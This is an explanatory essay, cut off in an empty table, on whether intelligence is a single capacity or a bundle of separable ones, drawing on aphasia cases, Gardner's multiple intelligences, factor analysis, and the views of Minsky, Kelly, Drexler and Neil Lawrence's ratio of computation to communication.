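# Is intelligence one capacity or a bundle of separable ones, such as communication and computation?

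## What the question is and how abilities are measured

Intelligence usually means the ability to reason, learn and solve problems. Psychologists have built tests of it for over a century, and computer scientists have tried to reproduce it in machines, but neither group has settled whether it is one property or several. On the *bundle view*, intelligence is a collection of capacities that can vary separately, which might include computation (transforming information by rules) and communication (exchanging information with others). On the *unity view*, intelligence is one property, either a single underlying ability or a single kind of success, such as success at reaching goals.

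Some people lose most of their language after brain damage but can still calculate. *Agrammatic but numerate* (Varley, Klessinger and colleagues, 2005) describes a man, S.A., with severe aphasia, the loss of language through brain injury. He could not name any of 60 pictures aloud. When he had to match spoken sentences such as "The man killed the lion" to one of two pictures, he scored 49 out of 100, no better than guessing. Yet on paper, in digits, he solved 19 of 20 problems in each of the four operations of arithmetic. His case is not typical. *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy* cites earlier case series in which the patients with global aphasia also had the worst trouble with numbers.

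The calculator could be said to have part of intelligence, a little intelligence, or none. The first answer treats arithmetic as one component among others. The second treats intelligence as a single quantity, of which the calculator has a small amount. The third implies that arithmetic counts only when combined with something else, perhaps understanding or the ability to turn to a different task. Few people would give the same answer for S.A., although he and the calculator have similar scores on a profile (a list of scores, one for each component) that covers only arithmetic and speech. Either the profile needs more components, or intelligence is something that such a list leaves out.

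### Four claims

"Intelligence is a bundle" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them may have no bearing on another.

The *claim about the word* is that "intelligence" refers to several things that speakers mistake for one. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap made a similar claim about "probability". As Chen (2026) recounts in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Carnap sorted the rival definitions of probability into two concepts, the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis and the long-run frequency of an event. He argued that no broader concept covers both, so people who don't say which one they mean will end up arguing about different things. If "intelligence" also has several meanings, we can't say whether a calculator is intelligent until we choose one.

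The *claim about scores* is that results on the different components vary separately across people. Knowing that someone is good with numbers would then give little or no clue to how well she explains herself. This is a claim about populations, and researchers can test it with statistics.

The *claim about mechanisms* is that different processes in the brain, or in the machine, produce the different performances. The natural evidence for this claim is a dissociation, a case in which one capacity is impaired or absent while another is intact. S.A. is such a case. A single patient has almost no effect on a correlation across thousands of people, but can be enough to show that two capacities do not depend entirely on the same process.

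The *claim about comparison* is that no single scale ranks every mind and machine. In Carnap's classification of concepts, which Chen also uses, "intelligent or not" is a classificatory concept, "more intelligent" a comparative one, and IQ a quantitative one. A system that beats another on every component is more intelligent however the components are weighted. But if each system leads on a different component, we can't say which is more intelligent without first choosing the weights.

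A person may accept one of these claims and reject another. Arms and legs have different bones, yet people with long arms tend to have long legs. In the same way, a mind could contain many separate mechanisms even if people who score well on one tend to score well on the others. Scores can also differ without any difference in mechanism. If two people have the same capacity to learn, but one has practised only chess and the other only bridge, each will do better at the game they practised. Someone who accepts separate scores and separate mechanisms can still combine the scores into a single scale, as decathlon organisers do when they add up points from ten events. Chen makes that comparison for IQ, which is a weighted average of subtests that the test's developers then rescale against other people's scores.

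### Meanings and definitions

Howard Gardner, a Harvard psychologist known for his theory of multiple intelligences, says he first argued for several relatively autonomous mental faculties while still treating "intelligence" as a single concept. Without at first intending to, he had separated the question of how many faculties there are from the question of how many meanings the word has. He later changed his mind about the word and distinguished three meanings in *On the Three Faces of Intelligence* (Gardner, 2002).

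Intelligence can mean a capacity of a species. A biologist who asks what distinguishes human intelligence from that of chimpanzees wants a general description, such as the capacity to solve complex problems or anticipate the future, and is not concerned with differences between individual people. Intelligence can also mean a trait, like height, or a set of traits on which testers rank individuals, as in "Susan is more intelligent than John". Gardner places both "unitarians" and "pluralists" among the testers under this meaning, because they disagree about how many traits there are but both assume that they are counting traits. The third meaning is a quality of a performance. Gardner's example is the pianist Alfred Brendel, whose interpretations a listener may call intelligent without claiming that his fingers are more accurate than anyone else's. This judgement requires some knowledge of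 the player's goals, the choices the genre leaves open and the values of those involved, and a listener can make it about playing he dislikes.

How intelligent the opening cases seem depends on which meaning is used. If intelligence is a ranking of individuals, a calculator ranks above nearly everyone on an arithmetic test. But "intelligent" hardly fits as a description of how the calculator performs, because it has no choice about how to multiply. Gardner warns that people who mix the meanings will misunderstand each other, so that someone who studies child development argues with a tester even though they don't disagree.

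Psychologists have asked one another to define intelligence. According to EBSCO's reference article, the *Journal of Educational Psychology* published the views of fourteen leading investigators in 1921, and Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman collected those of twenty-four experts in 1986. In *What Is Intelligence?*, Sternberg (1986) introduces the later set as two dozen definitions, or one per expert.

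*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists some 70 definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. The psychologist Anne Anastasi describes intelligence as "not a single, unitary ability, but rather a composite of several functions", while another psychologist, Arthur Jensen, describes it as "a general factor that runs through all types of performance". The two definitions may be compatible, because a composite of several functions could still yield scores with a common factor. Anastasi's is most naturally read as being about what goes into intelligent behaviour, which is close to the claim about mechanisms, and Jensen's is about what different performances have in common, which bears on the claim about scores.

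Two other definitions in the collection are relevant to the calculator. The *Columbia Encyclopedia* includes both calculating and using language fluently in one "general mental ability". The computer scientist John McCarthy counts only "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". Legg and Hutter think that the similarities between definitions outweigh the differences, and they base their own definition on the common features: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". If they are right, the claim about the word is weaker than the number of definitions suggests. But they chose those features selectively, since Jensen's definition does not mention goals, and neither does Edwin Boring's, which identifies intelligence with whatever intelligence tests measure. Legg and Hutter also acknowledge that it is hard to call any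 one definition objectively correct.

### Correlation, factors and components

The form of a test can decide the result. Chen points out that taking an IQ test requires communication, so a person with a communication difficulty may be unable to take one and yet be more intelligent than someone who takes it and does badly. The effect could be large. Varley and colleagues found that S.A. matched spoken numbers between 20 and 100 to the right digits only 46% of the time, so he would probably have seemed unable to do arithmetic if they had read the sums aloud.

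The basic tool for comparing people's scores on different tests is the correlation, a number between −1 and 1. To compute the correlation between two tests, a researcher first restates each score as its distance above or below that test's average, in units of the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the scores spread). The researcher then multiplies each person's two restated scores and averages the products across everyone. The correlation is positive when people who are above average on one test tend to be above average on the other, and zero when there is no such tendency in either direction.

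In an invented example, a large group takes four tests (vocabulary, arithmetic, completing a pattern, and rotating a shape in the mind), and every pair of tests correlates at 0.49. People who score one standard deviation above the mean on vocabulary will then score, on average, about half a standard deviation above the mean on arithmetic. Scores on different mental tests all correlate positively across people, a finding psychologists call the *positive manifold*.

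Factor analysis is a statistical method that explains correlations among many scores by a few unobserved variables, the factors. In the example one factor is enough. Write F for a person's standing on it, and suppose that each test score is

score = 0.7 × F + a part unique to that test,

where the unique parts are unrelated to F and to one another. The number 0.7 is the test's *loading* on the factor. Two tests then have only F in common, and the correlation between them is the product of their loadings, 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. That reproduces all six correlations exactly. The factor also accounts for 0.7² = 49% of the variance of each test, variance being the square of the standard deviation, and so for 49% of the variance of the four together. The other 51% is unique to the separate tests: some of it special skill, some of it plain error of measurement. When all the scores correlate positively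 and a single factor runs through them, that factor is the *general factor*, or *g*.

If the claim about scores were true, we would expect a different table. For example, vocabulary and arithmetic might correlate at 0.49, as might the two tests with shapes, while every correlation between the two pairs was zero. Reproducing those correlations would require two factors but no general factor above them.

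Principal component analysis looks similar but has a different purpose. A component is a weighted sum of the test scores themselves, and the first principal component is the sum that captures as much of their total variance as possible. If four tests all correlate with one another at 0.49, their weights are equal. Each test contributes a variance of 1 to the total of 4, and the first component accounts for 1 + 3 × 0.49 = 2.47 of that total, or about 62%.

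The same data therefore give 49% by one method and 62% by the other. *Constructs, Components, and Factor models*, a textbook chapter, explains that the factor model treats the factor as a cause of the scores, whereas a component is a consequence of them, a summary that need not explain why they correlate. In the chapter's example of six tests with unequal loadings, the figure is 45% for the factor and 52% for the component. The factor's percentage covers only variance that the tests share. The component's percentage also includes some of the variance unique to each test, because a component is a sum of scores that contain both kinds of variance.

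*Common Factor Analysis versus Principal Component Analysis* (de Winter and Dodou, 2016) gives a formula for the surplus in simple cases like this one. With one factor and equal loadings, the component's share is the factor's share plus the unique share divided by the number of tests. Here that is 0.49 + 0.51/4 = 0.6175. The surplus therefore shrinks as tests are added. When the tests have nothing in common, the factor's share is zero and the component's entire share is surplus.

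| Number of tests | Factor's share, all correlations 0.49 | First component's share, all correlations 0.49 | First component's share, all correlations 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 49% | 62% | 25% |
| 10 | 49% | 54% | 10% |
| 40 | 49% | 50% | 2.5% |

The last column shows why the two kinds of percentage should not be compared. With four unrelated tests, the first component still accounts for a quarter of the variance, while a common factor would account for none. A study that reports 62% from components has therefore not found a stronger general ability than one that reports 49% from factors. Both methods are widely used. The reviews that de Winter and Dodou cited found that 40% to 67% of exploratory analyses in several research fields used components and 12% to 34% used common factors. Jensen ran both on the same data and reported hardly any difference. The formula predicts this for long batteries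 of tests, but the choice of method matters when there are only four or five tests.

Neither percentage shows what the factor is. Quite different mechanisms can produce the same table of correlations, so a good fit for one factor counts against the claim about scores but leaves the claim about mechanisms open. Factor analysis also only describes differences between individuals, Gardner's second meaning. Legs are essential to walking, but the number of legs a person has correlates with hardly anything because nearly everyone has two. Similarly, a capacity that all humans had to the same degree would not show up in the table, however much it contributed to the intelligence of the species.

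### Terms for AI systems

The same methods apply to AI systems, with benchmarks in place of tests. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks used to score AI systems. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) warns that researchers mostly report the score as if it were the capability itself. A *large language model* (LLM) is an AI system trained to predict text, and LLMs are the basis of current chatbots and agents. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is a disputed term for AI that matches human ability in all areas. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) defines it as a system that can learn and perform almost any intellectual task that a human can, while *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) notes that writers often use it as shorthand for various kinds of highly capable systems.

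In a well-known scheme, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) grade systems from Level 0 to Level 5 by how well they perform compared with people, and separate narrow systems from general ones. In their table, as reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), the chess computer Deep Blue is at Level 4 among the narrow systems, while calculator software is at Level 0, "No AI". The calculator's grade reflects a prior decision about which kinds of computation count as AI, since a calculator beats every human at long division and Deep Blue is also narrow, as it only plays chess.

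## The case that intelligence is a collection of separate abilities

Anyone who divides intelligence into components has to decide which capacities to count. The best-known division is Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences, which he developed in the late 1970s and early 1980s. *The Science of Multiple Intelligences Theory* (Gardner and Moran, 2006) defines an intelligence as a biological and psychological potential to process information, which people can use to solve problems or make things that their culture values.

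Other psychologists had divided intelligence before Howard Gardner. *The Theory of Multiple Intelligences* (Davis, Christodoulou, Seider and Gardner, 2011), a handbook chapter, mentions Edward Thorndike's three parts (abstract, mechanical and social), Louis Thurstone's seven primary abilities and J. P. Guilford's 150 faculties. Gardner drew on studies of brain damage, prodigies, evolution and other cultures, rather than starting from test scores, and looked for capacities that stood out as distinct in several of these fields.

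### Gardner's criteria and list

Gardner set eight criteria for calling a capacity an intelligence. It should appear in relative isolation in some people. A stroke may destroy it and leave other capacities intact, or a prodigy or autistic savant may be far better at it than at anything else. S.A., who could do arithmetic but could not follow simple spoken sentences, is the kind of patient Gardner had in mind. The capacity should also have its own neural basis, develop along its own path, and have some precedent in other species and some value for survival. It should have a core set of mental operations, and people should be able to express it in symbols, as they do when they write music in notation. Psychometric tests should support it, and psychologists should be able to separate it from other intelligences in experiments.

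Most of these criteria concern mechanisms, and only the one about psychometric tests is directly relevant to the claim about scores. Gardner first identified seven intelligences and added naturalist intelligence in the mid-1990s.

| Intelligence | What it is an ability to do |
|---|---|
| Linguistic | Analyse information and create things with spoken or written language |
| Logical-mathematical | Develop equations and proofs, calculate, solve abstract problems |
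| Spatial | Recognise and manipulate spatial images, large or fine |
| Musical | Produce, remember and make sense of patterns of sound |
| Naturalist | Tell apart kinds of plants, animals and weather |
| Bodily-kinesthetic | Use one's body to solve problems or create things |
| Interpersonal | Understand other people's moods, desires and intentions |
| Intrapersonal | Understand one's own moods, desires and intentions |

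The candidates Gardner rejected show how he applies the criteria. He excludes attention because it has no content of its own, and people need it for both music and algebra. He excludes humour because a comedian can manage with two intelligences already on the list, using logical-mathematical intelligence to invert everyday reasoning and interpersonal intelligence to read the audience. Davis and colleagues likewise treat cooking as a mixture of intelligences. They also doubt that morality is an intelligence, since Martin Luther King and Slobodan Milošević both used linguistic intelligence, for opposite ends.

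Gardner's list of intelligences includes neither communication nor computation. Communication would draw mainly on the linguistic and interpersonal intelligences. Computation is part of every intelligence, because Gardner (2004) describes an intelligence as "the computational power of a mental system". Someone with strong linguistic intelligence computes easily with language, and someone with strong musical intelligence computes easily with sound. On this account, computation can't be a separate component alongside communication.

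The philosopher John White objected that a psychologist with different training would have chosen other criteria and found other intelligences. Davis and colleagues concede some subjectivity, but reply that anyone who divides intelligence must settle on some criteria or else defend each one with another forever. That is a fair answer, but it makes the number eight look less like a discovery. They also expect musical intelligence to contain smaller ones for rhythm, harmony, melody and timbre, but don't list these, partly because teachers would find so many unwieldy, which has no bearing on how many mechanisms the brain contains.

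### The test of independence

Gardner also makes the claim about scores, but vaguely. Davis and colleagues write that a person with a particular aptitude in one intelligence will not necessarily have a comparable aptitude in another. This is true of any two tests that correlate at less than 1, so hardly anyone would deny it. But Gardner once accepted a much stricter standard. In *Why multiple intelligences theory is a neuromyth*, Waterhouse (2023) quotes him and Walters as saying that a significant correlation between the faculties, on appropriate assessments, would invalidate their supposed independence.

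In *Beyond g* (2006), Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon measured those correlations. They gave 200 people two tests for each of the eight intelligences and a separate measure of general cognitive ability. Most of the eight areas included a nonverbal test. Every test of a purely cognitive ability correlated significantly with the general measure. The musical tests, the bodily-kinesthetic tests and one of the two intrapersonal tests did not. The correlations among the tests formed a positive manifold, and factor analysis yielded a large general factor. The tests with the highest loadings on it were a mathematical reasoning test and a naturalist test that required people to classify things.

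By the standard that Gardner and Walters set, this result refutes independence for most of the list. However, "significantly" means only that chance is an unlikely explanation. With 200 people, a correlation of about 0.14 is significant at the usual 5% level, but two tests with that correlation share only 2% of their variance. Weak correlations would not have produced a large general factor, so that factor is stronger evidence against Gardner than the significance of the separate correlations.

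Gardner's main defence is that standard tests all draw on linguistic and logical-mathematical intelligence, whatever they are meant to measure, and that this is why their results correlate. Gardner and Moran want "intelligence-fair" assessments, which observe an ability in its natural setting, such as movement for bodily intelligence or dealing with other people for interpersonal intelligence. The nonverbal tests in Visser's study count against part of this defence, since a shared dependence on language can't explain their correlations. But a classification task can require reasoning even if it contains no words, which might be why a naturalist test loaded so highly on the general factor.

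Gardner can cite the exceptions in Visser's results as support, because musical and bodily abilities are on his list and did separate from general ability. A defender of general intelligence can answer that keeping rhythm or balance was never part of intelligence, so their separation is no surprise. The correlations can't settle this, because the two sides disagree about which abilities should have been in the study.

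Gardner's other replies drop the claim that the intelligences are strictly independent. Davis and colleagues accept that there is considerable evidence for *g*, and write that Gardner has never denied that it exists or that it is useful for some purposes. They question what it means, suggesting that it might reflect speed, a readiness to follow instructions, or the motivation to do well at an artificial task. Gardner and Moran suggest that correlations could also arise from the way intelligences interact. They describe "searchlight" profiles, common among politicians, in which several intelligences are of similar strength, and "laserlike" profiles, common among artists and scientists, in which one or two dominate. This makes the theory difficult to test, because no correlation would count against it if high correlations are a sign of interaction and low ones are a sign of independence.

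Davis and colleagues propose a test that the theory could fail. The smaller abilities within one intelligence should correlate more highly with each other than with those in another. If two spatial tests correlated at 0.7, two musical tests also correlated at 0.7, and each spatial test correlated at 0.3 with each musical one, the theory would pass, even though every correlation is positive and a general factor would appear. It would fail if the spatial tests correlated as highly with the musical tests as with each other. Predicting this pattern is a much weaker claim than saying the intelligences are independent, and many people who believe in *g* could accept it.

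*"Neuromyths" and Multiple Intelligences (MI) Theory* (2021) quotes Gardner's admission that he made no significant effort to create tests for multiple intelligences, and his worry that they would lead adults to label a child "musically smart but spatially dumb". He and his colleagues did produce assessments for preschool children, and found distinctive profiles in children as young as three or four. But uneven profiles are compatible with a strong general factor, since scores on each test also partly reflect something specific to that test.

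Gardner still holds his theory, and in *The Dissociation between Linguistic Intelligence and Logical-Mathematical Intelligence* (2026) he describes the intelligences as "relatively separate intellectual computational systems". *The shared variance amongst the measures of individual differences and trait EI* (2026) describes the evidence for his theory as scant and says that most researchers prefer a hierarchy with narrow abilities at the bottom and a general one at the top.

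### Minsky's suitcase words

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, came to see intelligence as a bundle of abilities through trying to build a mind. In the 1970s, he and Seymour Papert worked on a machine that used a robotic arm and a video camera to stack children's blocks. They had to give it many skills for a task that seems to require one simple skill. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Minsky argued that thinking breaks down into simple, specialised processes, which *Discover* magazine describes as working together like individuals in a society.

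He calls each of these processes an agent. One agent, Builder, makes towers only by switching on other agents. One of these chooses where to start, one adds a block and one decides when the tower is high enough. The agent that adds a block relies on others to find the block, pick it up and put it in place. No single agent can build a tower, and someone who looked inside the system for that ability would find only the agents and the connections between them.

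Minsky thought that many of our words for the mind hide this kind of structure. In the 1998 Edge interview *Consciousness Is a Big Suitcase*, he calls words such as "intuition" and "consciousness" suitcase words, because people pack into them many things about the mind that they can't yet explain, then treat the contents as one thing with no parts to analyse. In a passage quoted by the education writer Stephen Downes, Minsky estimates that consciousness involves perhaps 40 or 50 different mechanisms. On this view, each mechanism needs its own explanation, so it is a mistake to ask how consciousness works before separating them.

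Minsky's examples in that passage are not about intelligence, but the same reasoning applies to it. If intelligence is what many unintelligent agents produce together, then "intelligence" is a suitcase word too. Minsky would then be using the claim about mechanisms to support the claim about the word.

That reason is not enough by itself. Digestion also involves many mechanisms, including chewing, acid, enzymes and absorption, and each needs its own explanation. Yet "digestion" has one clear meaning, because they all help turn food into something the body can use. Someone who defines intelligence as success at reaching goals could likewise accept every one of Minsky's agents and still hold that the word names one thing. His account also implies nothing about test scores, since separate mechanisms can produce correlated scores.

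### Kelly's argument against a single scale

Minsky's idea of a society of mind reappears in an essay by the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who applies it to predictions of superhuman AI. Kelly (2017) argues that these predictions depend on assumptions with no evidence behind them, and offers five claims in their place:

1. Intelligence has many dimensions, so it means nothing to call a machine "smarter than humans".
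2. People don't have general-purpose minds, and AIs won't have them either.
3. Cost will limit how far anyone can reproduce human thinking in other materials.
4. No dimension of intelligence is infinite.
5. Intelligence is only one factor in progress.

The last three don't depend on the bundle view. For the third, Kelly argues that two computers are equivalent only if time and memory are unlimited, and that in real time the material a system is made of affects which kinds of thinking it can do well. For the fifth, he points out that experiments on living cells take months or years however clever the experimenter is.

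Kelly begins his argument for the first claim with evolution. Every living species has an equally long line of ancestors, and none is a rung on the way to another, so the old picture of a ladder with humans at the top is wrong. He thinks the ladder of intelligence is the same mistake, and challenges the reader to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel. He argues that each kind of mind combines strong abilities with weak ones. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no human could do, and he calls a calculator "a genius in math".

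Kelly admits animals might share some general intelligence, but says we have no single metric for it. The lack of a metric is weaker evidence than he suggests, since people could tell hot water from cold before thermometers existed. His examples are better evidence, because squirrels beat us on one dimension even though we beat them on others.

Written out in full, with the steps that Kelly leaves unstated, the argument against "smarter than humans" runs:

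1. Intelligence consists of many dimensions, each with its own scale.
2. There is no correct way to weigh one dimension against another.
3. So one mind is smarter than another only if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one.
4. No AI will be at least as good as humans on every dimension.
5. So no AI will be smarter than humans.

The argument depends on the fourth premise, Kelly's claim that AI systems will exceed us in many dimensions, "but no one entity will do all we do better". Without it, a machine could lead on every dimension, however many there are, and would then be smarter than us under any weighting. Kelly supports the premise with an analogy from industry, where after 200 years no single machine can beat an average person at every physical task, and with the engineer's maxim that nobody can optimise everything at once. The maxim implies that a specialised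 machine has an advantage over a general one at its speciality, but not that a general machine must fall short of humans at something. Showing that would take more evidence about machines.

Even with the fourth premise, the argument does not quite establish Kelly's conclusion that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. If no machine will ever beat us on every dimension, the phrase will be false of every machine, but it will still have a meaning. To show that it is meaningless, Kelly would have to deny that a machine that beat us at everything was smarter than us, and his examples give no reason to deny this.

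Kelly's claim about comparison doesn't commit him to any view about how people's test scores correlate. A comment on his essay in The New Atlantis argues that there is no meaningful answer to whether a dog, a crow or a chimpanzee is most intelligent, because dogs read human gestures and tones of voice in ways that chimpanzees can't, and crows use tools in ways that dogs can't. The comment also accepts that people who are good at some cognitive tasks tend to be good at others. These views are consistent because a correlation among humans doesn't determine how much weight to give each ability when comparing dogs with crows.

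### Drexler on learning and doing

Gardner and Kelly divide intelligence by what it deals with, such as music, numbers or the location of acorns. In *Why intelligence isn’t a thing*, Eric Drexler, a researcher known for his early work on nanotechnology, instead separates the ability to learn from the ability to do things. He points out that we call children intelligent because of what they can learn and adults intelligent because of what they can do. A child may have few skills but acquire new ones quickly. An adult may have great expertise but learn nothing, as in Drexler's example of a person with anterograde amnesia, who can no longer form new memories.

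Drexler's claim is about the word "intelligence", which he holds has two meanings. His amnesia example adds evidence for separate mechanisms, though the dissociation is less clean than he suggests. People with anterograde amnesia typically can't remember new events, but many can still learn a new physical skill through practice. Davis and colleagues likewise note that memory for events and memory for how to do things depend on different neural systems. Learning may therefore itself be a bundle of separable abilities.

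Drexler is mainly interested in machines. He says that people normally learn as they act, but AI developers typically separate learning from acting. They train a system on data they have selected, test it, and then deploy it, and they can use data gathered from many copies to train the next version. A deployed system can be very good at its tasks without changing itself as it works. Drexler concludes that intelligence is a problem-solving resource that people can organise in many ways, and that it need not take the form of a single being with a will of its own. He accepts that developers could build powerful agents, but thinks they have equally capable and more manageable alternatives.

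Learning and doing are less separate in an LLM than this description suggests. A deployed LLM can often do a new task after reading a few examples in its instructions, although its stored parameters stay the same. It is unclear whether to call this learning or doing. But the distinction is still useful for the calculator, which does arithmetic extremely well and can't learn anything. It has a narrow form of intelligence if the word means what a system can do, but none if it means the ability to learn.

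### Weak and strong bundle views

These writers agree that intelligence has parts but disagree about how useful the word "intelligence" is. On the *weak bundle view*, intelligence has several components, which may be correlated. On the *strong bundle view*, the word is not useful, and we should replace it with descriptions of particular abilities.

Gardner now defends something close to the weak view, since he accepts that *g* exists and claims only relative independence. Drexler does too, since he divides intelligence in two but still calls it a resource. Kelly is closer to the strong view when he compares humans with machines, but he still speaks of "intelligences", so he must think they have something in common.

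Loukides (2022), in *The Problem with Intelligence*, defends the strong view that intelligence has no single definition and shouldn't have one, because what counts as intelligent depends on the application. A shopping site's recommendations are a success if the customer wants one item in ten, but a self-driving car that was right one time in ten would be a disaster. He thinks these standards differ in kind, so we couldn't rate the two systems on one scale with different pass marks. He recognises that a model that works in over 600 contexts is an important achievement, but sees no need to decide whether it has general intelligence.

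Evidence for the weak view does not automatically support the strong one. The heart, lungs and joints can fail separately, but it is still informative to hear that someone is in better health than her brother. To establish the strong view, Loukides would have to show that calling something intelligent does not help us predict any further ability. This is hard to maintain for human beings. He says that mathematical, linguistic and artistic ability rarely go together, but scores on the cognitive tests in Visser's sample correlated, so a high score on one helped predict the others. The strong view is more plausible for comparisons between an eagle and a chess program, because a correlation among people does not help predict what either can do.

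## Communication and computation as the parts of intelligence

In *Living Together* (2017), the machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence, unlike Gardner, counts both communication and computation among five components of intelligence. He argues that the balance between these two is the fundamental difference between people and computers.

### Lawrence's five components

Lawrence calls one agent more intelligent than another if, given the same goal and information, it reaches the goal using less of some resource, such as energy. When you fetch a ball you've kicked over a fence, the direct route usually uses the least energy, but a longer route with some cover may use less in the end if the ball is in an angry neighbour's garden. So far this is a unity view, since it makes intelligence a single kind of success. Lawrence introduces the components when he asks what an agent needs to succeed.

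The agent must choose a route before it knows how things will turn out, so it needs to predict. Lawrence takes the requirements for prediction from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intelligence that could foresee everything. It would need a *model* of how the world works, such as Newton's laws for a bouncing ball, *data* about the present, such as where the ball is now, and enough *computation* to work out what follows. Laplace knew that nobody could have all this, so he proposed using probability to deal with our ignorance. Lawrence accordingly adds *measured scepticism*, which means treating the model and the data as incomplete without rejecting them entirely.

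The fifth component is *communication*. Lawrence calls it a side effect of his definition, because an agent can save resources by getting data from others and sharing the computing with them. Other agents also change the environment, so knowing what they intend makes prediction easier. Even an agent that sends no messages communicates to some extent, since others can guess its goals from its actions.

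This argument shows that communication is useful, but Lawrence needs to show that it is necessary, like the other components. A castaway can plan how to find water without talking to anyone, but not without some model of the island. The five components are also different kinds of thing. A model and data are things an agent has, computation and communication are things it does, and scepticism is closer to an attitude. The bundle view requires the components to vary separately, and nothing in the argument implies that they do.

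### The embodiment factor

Lawrence doesn't try to score the five components. He picks out two of them and divides one by the other:

embodiment factor = computing power / communication bandwidth

An intelligence with a high embodiment factor can share only a tiny part of what it computes. One with a very low factor could share everything, and Lawrence thinks it would hardly be distinct from the agents it shared with. His figures are rough orders of magnitude.

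| | Desktop computer | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 10 gigaflops (10¹⁰ operations per second) | 1 exaflop (10¹⁸ operations per second) |
| Communication bandwidth | 1 gigabit per second (10⁹ bits) | 100 bits per second |
| Embodiment factor | 10 | 10¹⁶ |

The operations are floating-point operations, single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication. A bit is the information gained from learning the result of a fair coin toss. Lawrence rounds the human bandwidth up from an estimate of 60 bits per second for talking or reading. His figure for human computing power is an estimate of what a computer would need to simulate a brain, and he puts a question mark beside it. The formula and the table both divide computation by communication, but his abstract divides communication by computation, which would make the human figure 10⁻¹⁶.

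In a later talk, *Mind and Machine Intelligence*, Lawrence restates the factor as the time an agent would need to communicate one second of its computation. He introduces it with the example of Jean-Dominique Bauby, the editor of French *Elle*, who lost almost all movement after a stroke in 1995 and wrote a memoir by blinking his left eye to select letters. Each word took two minutes, which at 12 bits per word is 6 bits per minute. A person speaking 160 words per minute communicates about 2,000 bits in that minute. Lawrence says a typical computer could communicate a second of its computation in a couple of minutes, while a human speaker would need 15 billion years.

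The table in the same talk gives the speaker 5 billion years and Bauby 15 trillion. That makes Bauby 3,000 times slower, but the rates of 2,000 and 6 bits make him only about 330 times slower. If the brain performs 16 billion billion calculations per second, as Lawrence says in the talk, and each counts as one bit, the speaker needs 15 billion years and Bauby about 5 trillion. The table probably swaps the 5 and the 15. Lawrence (2026) was still using it in July 2026. The error hardly affects his point, since the times are enormous either way.

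Lawrence compares a person to a Formula 1 car with bicycle wheels, and a computer to a go-kart with a small engine but sensible tyres. He argues that because we can say so little of what we think, we put a lot of thought into choosing what to say and modelling the people we say it to. He illustrates this with a scene the screenwriter Beau Willimon described to him. A man who knows that his partner's mother has been seriously ill comes home, finds his partner silent on the sofa, and goes to make her favourite hot drink. When she hears the kettle boil, she bursts into tears because she realises he knows what has happened. Very little information, in the mathematical sense, has passed between them. Lawrence likens it to a parity check, a single bit that confirms that a message arrived as sent.

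### The general vehicle

Lawrence also rejects the idea of artificial general intelligence. In *The Atomic Human*, his book on human and machine intelligence, he compares it to an "artificial general vehicle". He told Monocle that no vehicle is right for both going to the shop at the end of the road and getting to New York.

The comparison fits his definition of intelligence as reaching a goal with fewer resources well, since an airliner uses far more resources than a trip to the shop needs. But neither the comparison nor Kelly's maxim that nobody can optimise everything at once shows that a general system must fall short of people, because people aren't the best possible system for every task either.

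The comparison also likens general intelligence to a single vehicle, when it could be more like the traveller. Someone who can choose whether to walk, drive or fly has a general ability to get to places, even though each means of transport is specialised. A computer system that chooses among specialised programs could be general in the same way. The comparison therefore counts against a single mechanism that is optimal for every task, but it doesn't rule out a system that is competent at all of them.

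### What the ratio measures

The embodiment factor divides operations by bits, so its value depends on the units used. Someone who counted the 64 bits in a typical floating-point number would get a ratio 64 times higher. The human figure of 10¹⁶ could also be much too high, though nobody knows by how much, because it is based on the operations needed to simulate a brain. That number is a poor guide to how much a brain computes, just as simulating a pocket calculator transistor by transistor takes far more operations than the sums the calculator does.

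A higher factor doesn't mean more intelligence. Bauby's stroke multiplied his factor by several hundred, although by Lawrence's account he thought as fast as before. The factor is a ratio, so doubling both an agent's computing power and its bandwidth leaves the factor unchanged, even if the agent can then do far more. Lawrence claims that the factor largely dictates what kind of intelligence an agent has, and he doesn't use it to rank anyone. His claim works only if the factor has a reasonably definite value.

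Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people take in and act on information at only about 10 bits per second, whatever they are doing, counting only the differences that matter to the task. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. Each character of English text carries only about 1 bit because the earlier ones make it easy to predict, so the typist works at about 10 bits per second. A champion at solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds before starting. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so he took in 65 bits, or about 12 per second. The measurements they collected range from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to as many as 50 for recognising objects, so the estimate of 10 is accurate only to an order of magnitude.

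Estimates of the rate at which speech alone conveys information differ by a factor of three. One widely cited study of 17 languages arrived at 39 bits per second. Bergey and DeDeo (2024), in *From "um" to "yeah"*, used an LLM to measure how surprising each word in recorded English conversation was, given the words before it, and got 13 bits per second. They explain that a listener who has followed the conversation can partly predict the next word, so it carries less information than it would out of context. Both figures are for people talking at an ordinary speed, but they rest on different assumptions about how much the listener already knows.

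The low figures also leave out much of what people do. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) points out that pressing a key slightly harder doesn't count in a typist's rate, because it doesn't change the text, though it would count on a piano. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports an objection from Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who argue that the limit of 10 bits per second applies to deliberate thought and not to the unconscious control of movement, which they think carries most of a person's information. Rates for the senses are far higher. Zheng and Meister calculate that the 6 million colour-sensitive cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second.

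If we keep Lawrence's exaflop and change only the channel, the human embodiment factor varies by a factor of more than a hundred million.

| Human channel | Bits per second | Embodiment factor |
|---|---|---|
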